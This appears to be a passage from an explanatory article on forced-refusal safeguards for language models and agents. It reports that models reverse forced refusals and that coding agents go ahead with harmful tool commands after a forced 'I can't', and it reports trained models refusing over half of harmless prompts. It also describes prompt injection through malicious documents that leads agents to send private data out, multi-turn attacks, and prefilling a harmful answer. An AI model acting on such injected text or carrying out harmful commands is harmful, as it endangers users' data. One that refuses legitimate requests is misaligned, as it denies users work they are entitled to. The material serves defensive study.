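If the software forces "Sorry, I can't" at the start of the reasoning, the model can still reverse the refusal later in the reasoning. It may conclude that the request is harmless, which is useful if the detector flagged a harmless request by mistake but dangerous if the model then answers a harmful one. The user may never see the forced words, because many services hide or summarize the reasoning. Anthropic, for instance, omits the text of Haiku 5.5's reasoning by default.

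The software can instead let the model reason freely and force the refusal at the start of the answer. The model may by then have written several pages planning a helpful reply, which would probably make it more likely to abandon the refusal as it continues. If the service shows the reasoning, that text may contain harmful details.

Skipping the reasoning and forcing the answer to start with a refusal avoids both problems and saves computing time, but the model then can't correct a false alarm.

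The forced-refusal experiments by Qi, Leong, Hahm and their colleagues didn't compare these placements, so the choice rests on indirect evidence. The most relevant evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, whose format has the model write an assessment, then a decision, then a reply. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B without the decision line, safety fell on every test set, and against human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. Assessing the danger was evidently not enough unless the model also wrote a decision just before it answered, which suggests that a forced refusal belongs at the start of the answer too.

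### Agents that act through tools

An agent can cause harm without writing anything harmful to the user, because the surrounding software carries out the commands it sends to tools. If the model writes "Sorry, I can't leave this unfinished" and then a valid command to delete a file, many systems will execute the command, because they extract commands and ignore the text around them. Hahm and colleagues' coding agents often went ahead with harmful tasks this way after a forced "I can't".

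In a long task, the agent also writes a new reply, with a new first token, after each tool result, and the harmful step may be the twentieth. A detector that reads only the user's original request can't flag a malicious instruction that the agent later finds on a web page. The operator would have to run the detector before each step, including on the text that the tools return.

Developers can sometimes force an agent's first move by requiring its reply to contain a tool call. This resembles a prefill because the reply cannot consist only of a refusal. Anthropic now returns an error for such requests on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, so these models can decline to use a tool.

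For agents, a guarantee about actions is more useful than one about words. In October, Anthropic restricted the tool its hosted agents use to open web pages, so that it opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. If an address appears only in the model's own output or in an attached document, the software returns an error. This makes it harder for an attacker to use a malicious document to trick an agent into sending private data to the attacker's site.

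A software rule that blocks an agent from certain web pages applies whatever the model writes, at any temperature and after any fine-tuning, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the web. It is the equivalent of a fixed refusal message for actions, because the software blocks the step without relying on the model to stop. The rule will also block some legitimate requests, and it doesn't prevent harm through the pages it still allows.

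### Conversations in which harm builds up

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. Forcing a refusal at the last turn can't take back what the model has already revealed, so the detector has to recognize where the conversation is heading. GradSafe, the basis of GCD's detector, usually failed to recognize this in the tests described earlier.

Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in their forced-decision test because their software already had the conversations labeled as harmful, so r was in effect 1. They used reinforcement learning on scripted attacks and ordinary chats to train the models to detect harmful conversations themselves. In the version shown below, the model earned a reward if its last decision matched the known type of conversation and a reply followed, but no judge read the reply.

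The table shows the percentage of safe replies in multi-turn attacks and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused. XSB, like XSTest, consists of prompts that tend to provoke unnecessary refusals.

| Model | Safe, average of five test sets | Safe, attacks written by people | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
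| With instructions only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| With training | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| With instructions only | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| With training | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Instructions alone made the Llama model only a little safer, while training made both models much safer. But attacks written by people still succeeded against the trained Llama model about 40% of the time. Ma and colleagues call the unnecessary refusals a modest drawback, which is hard to accept when both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless XSB prompts. The attackers' messages were fixed in advance, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker responds to each refusal.

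Unlike preset tokens, this training changes the weights, and it gives some protection even when someone else controls the start of the reply. When the software forced a COMPLY decision, the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones, and one version of the Llama model was about as safe as when it made its own decision. The protection weakened when the software forced a REFUSE decision and then supplied the start of a harmful answer. The trained Llama model withstood a few tokens of that answer and then gradually became less safe, while the trained Qwen model did little better than its untrained version. Ma and colleagues' threat model covers only people who control the user's messages, so it excludes anyone who can write that much of the reply.
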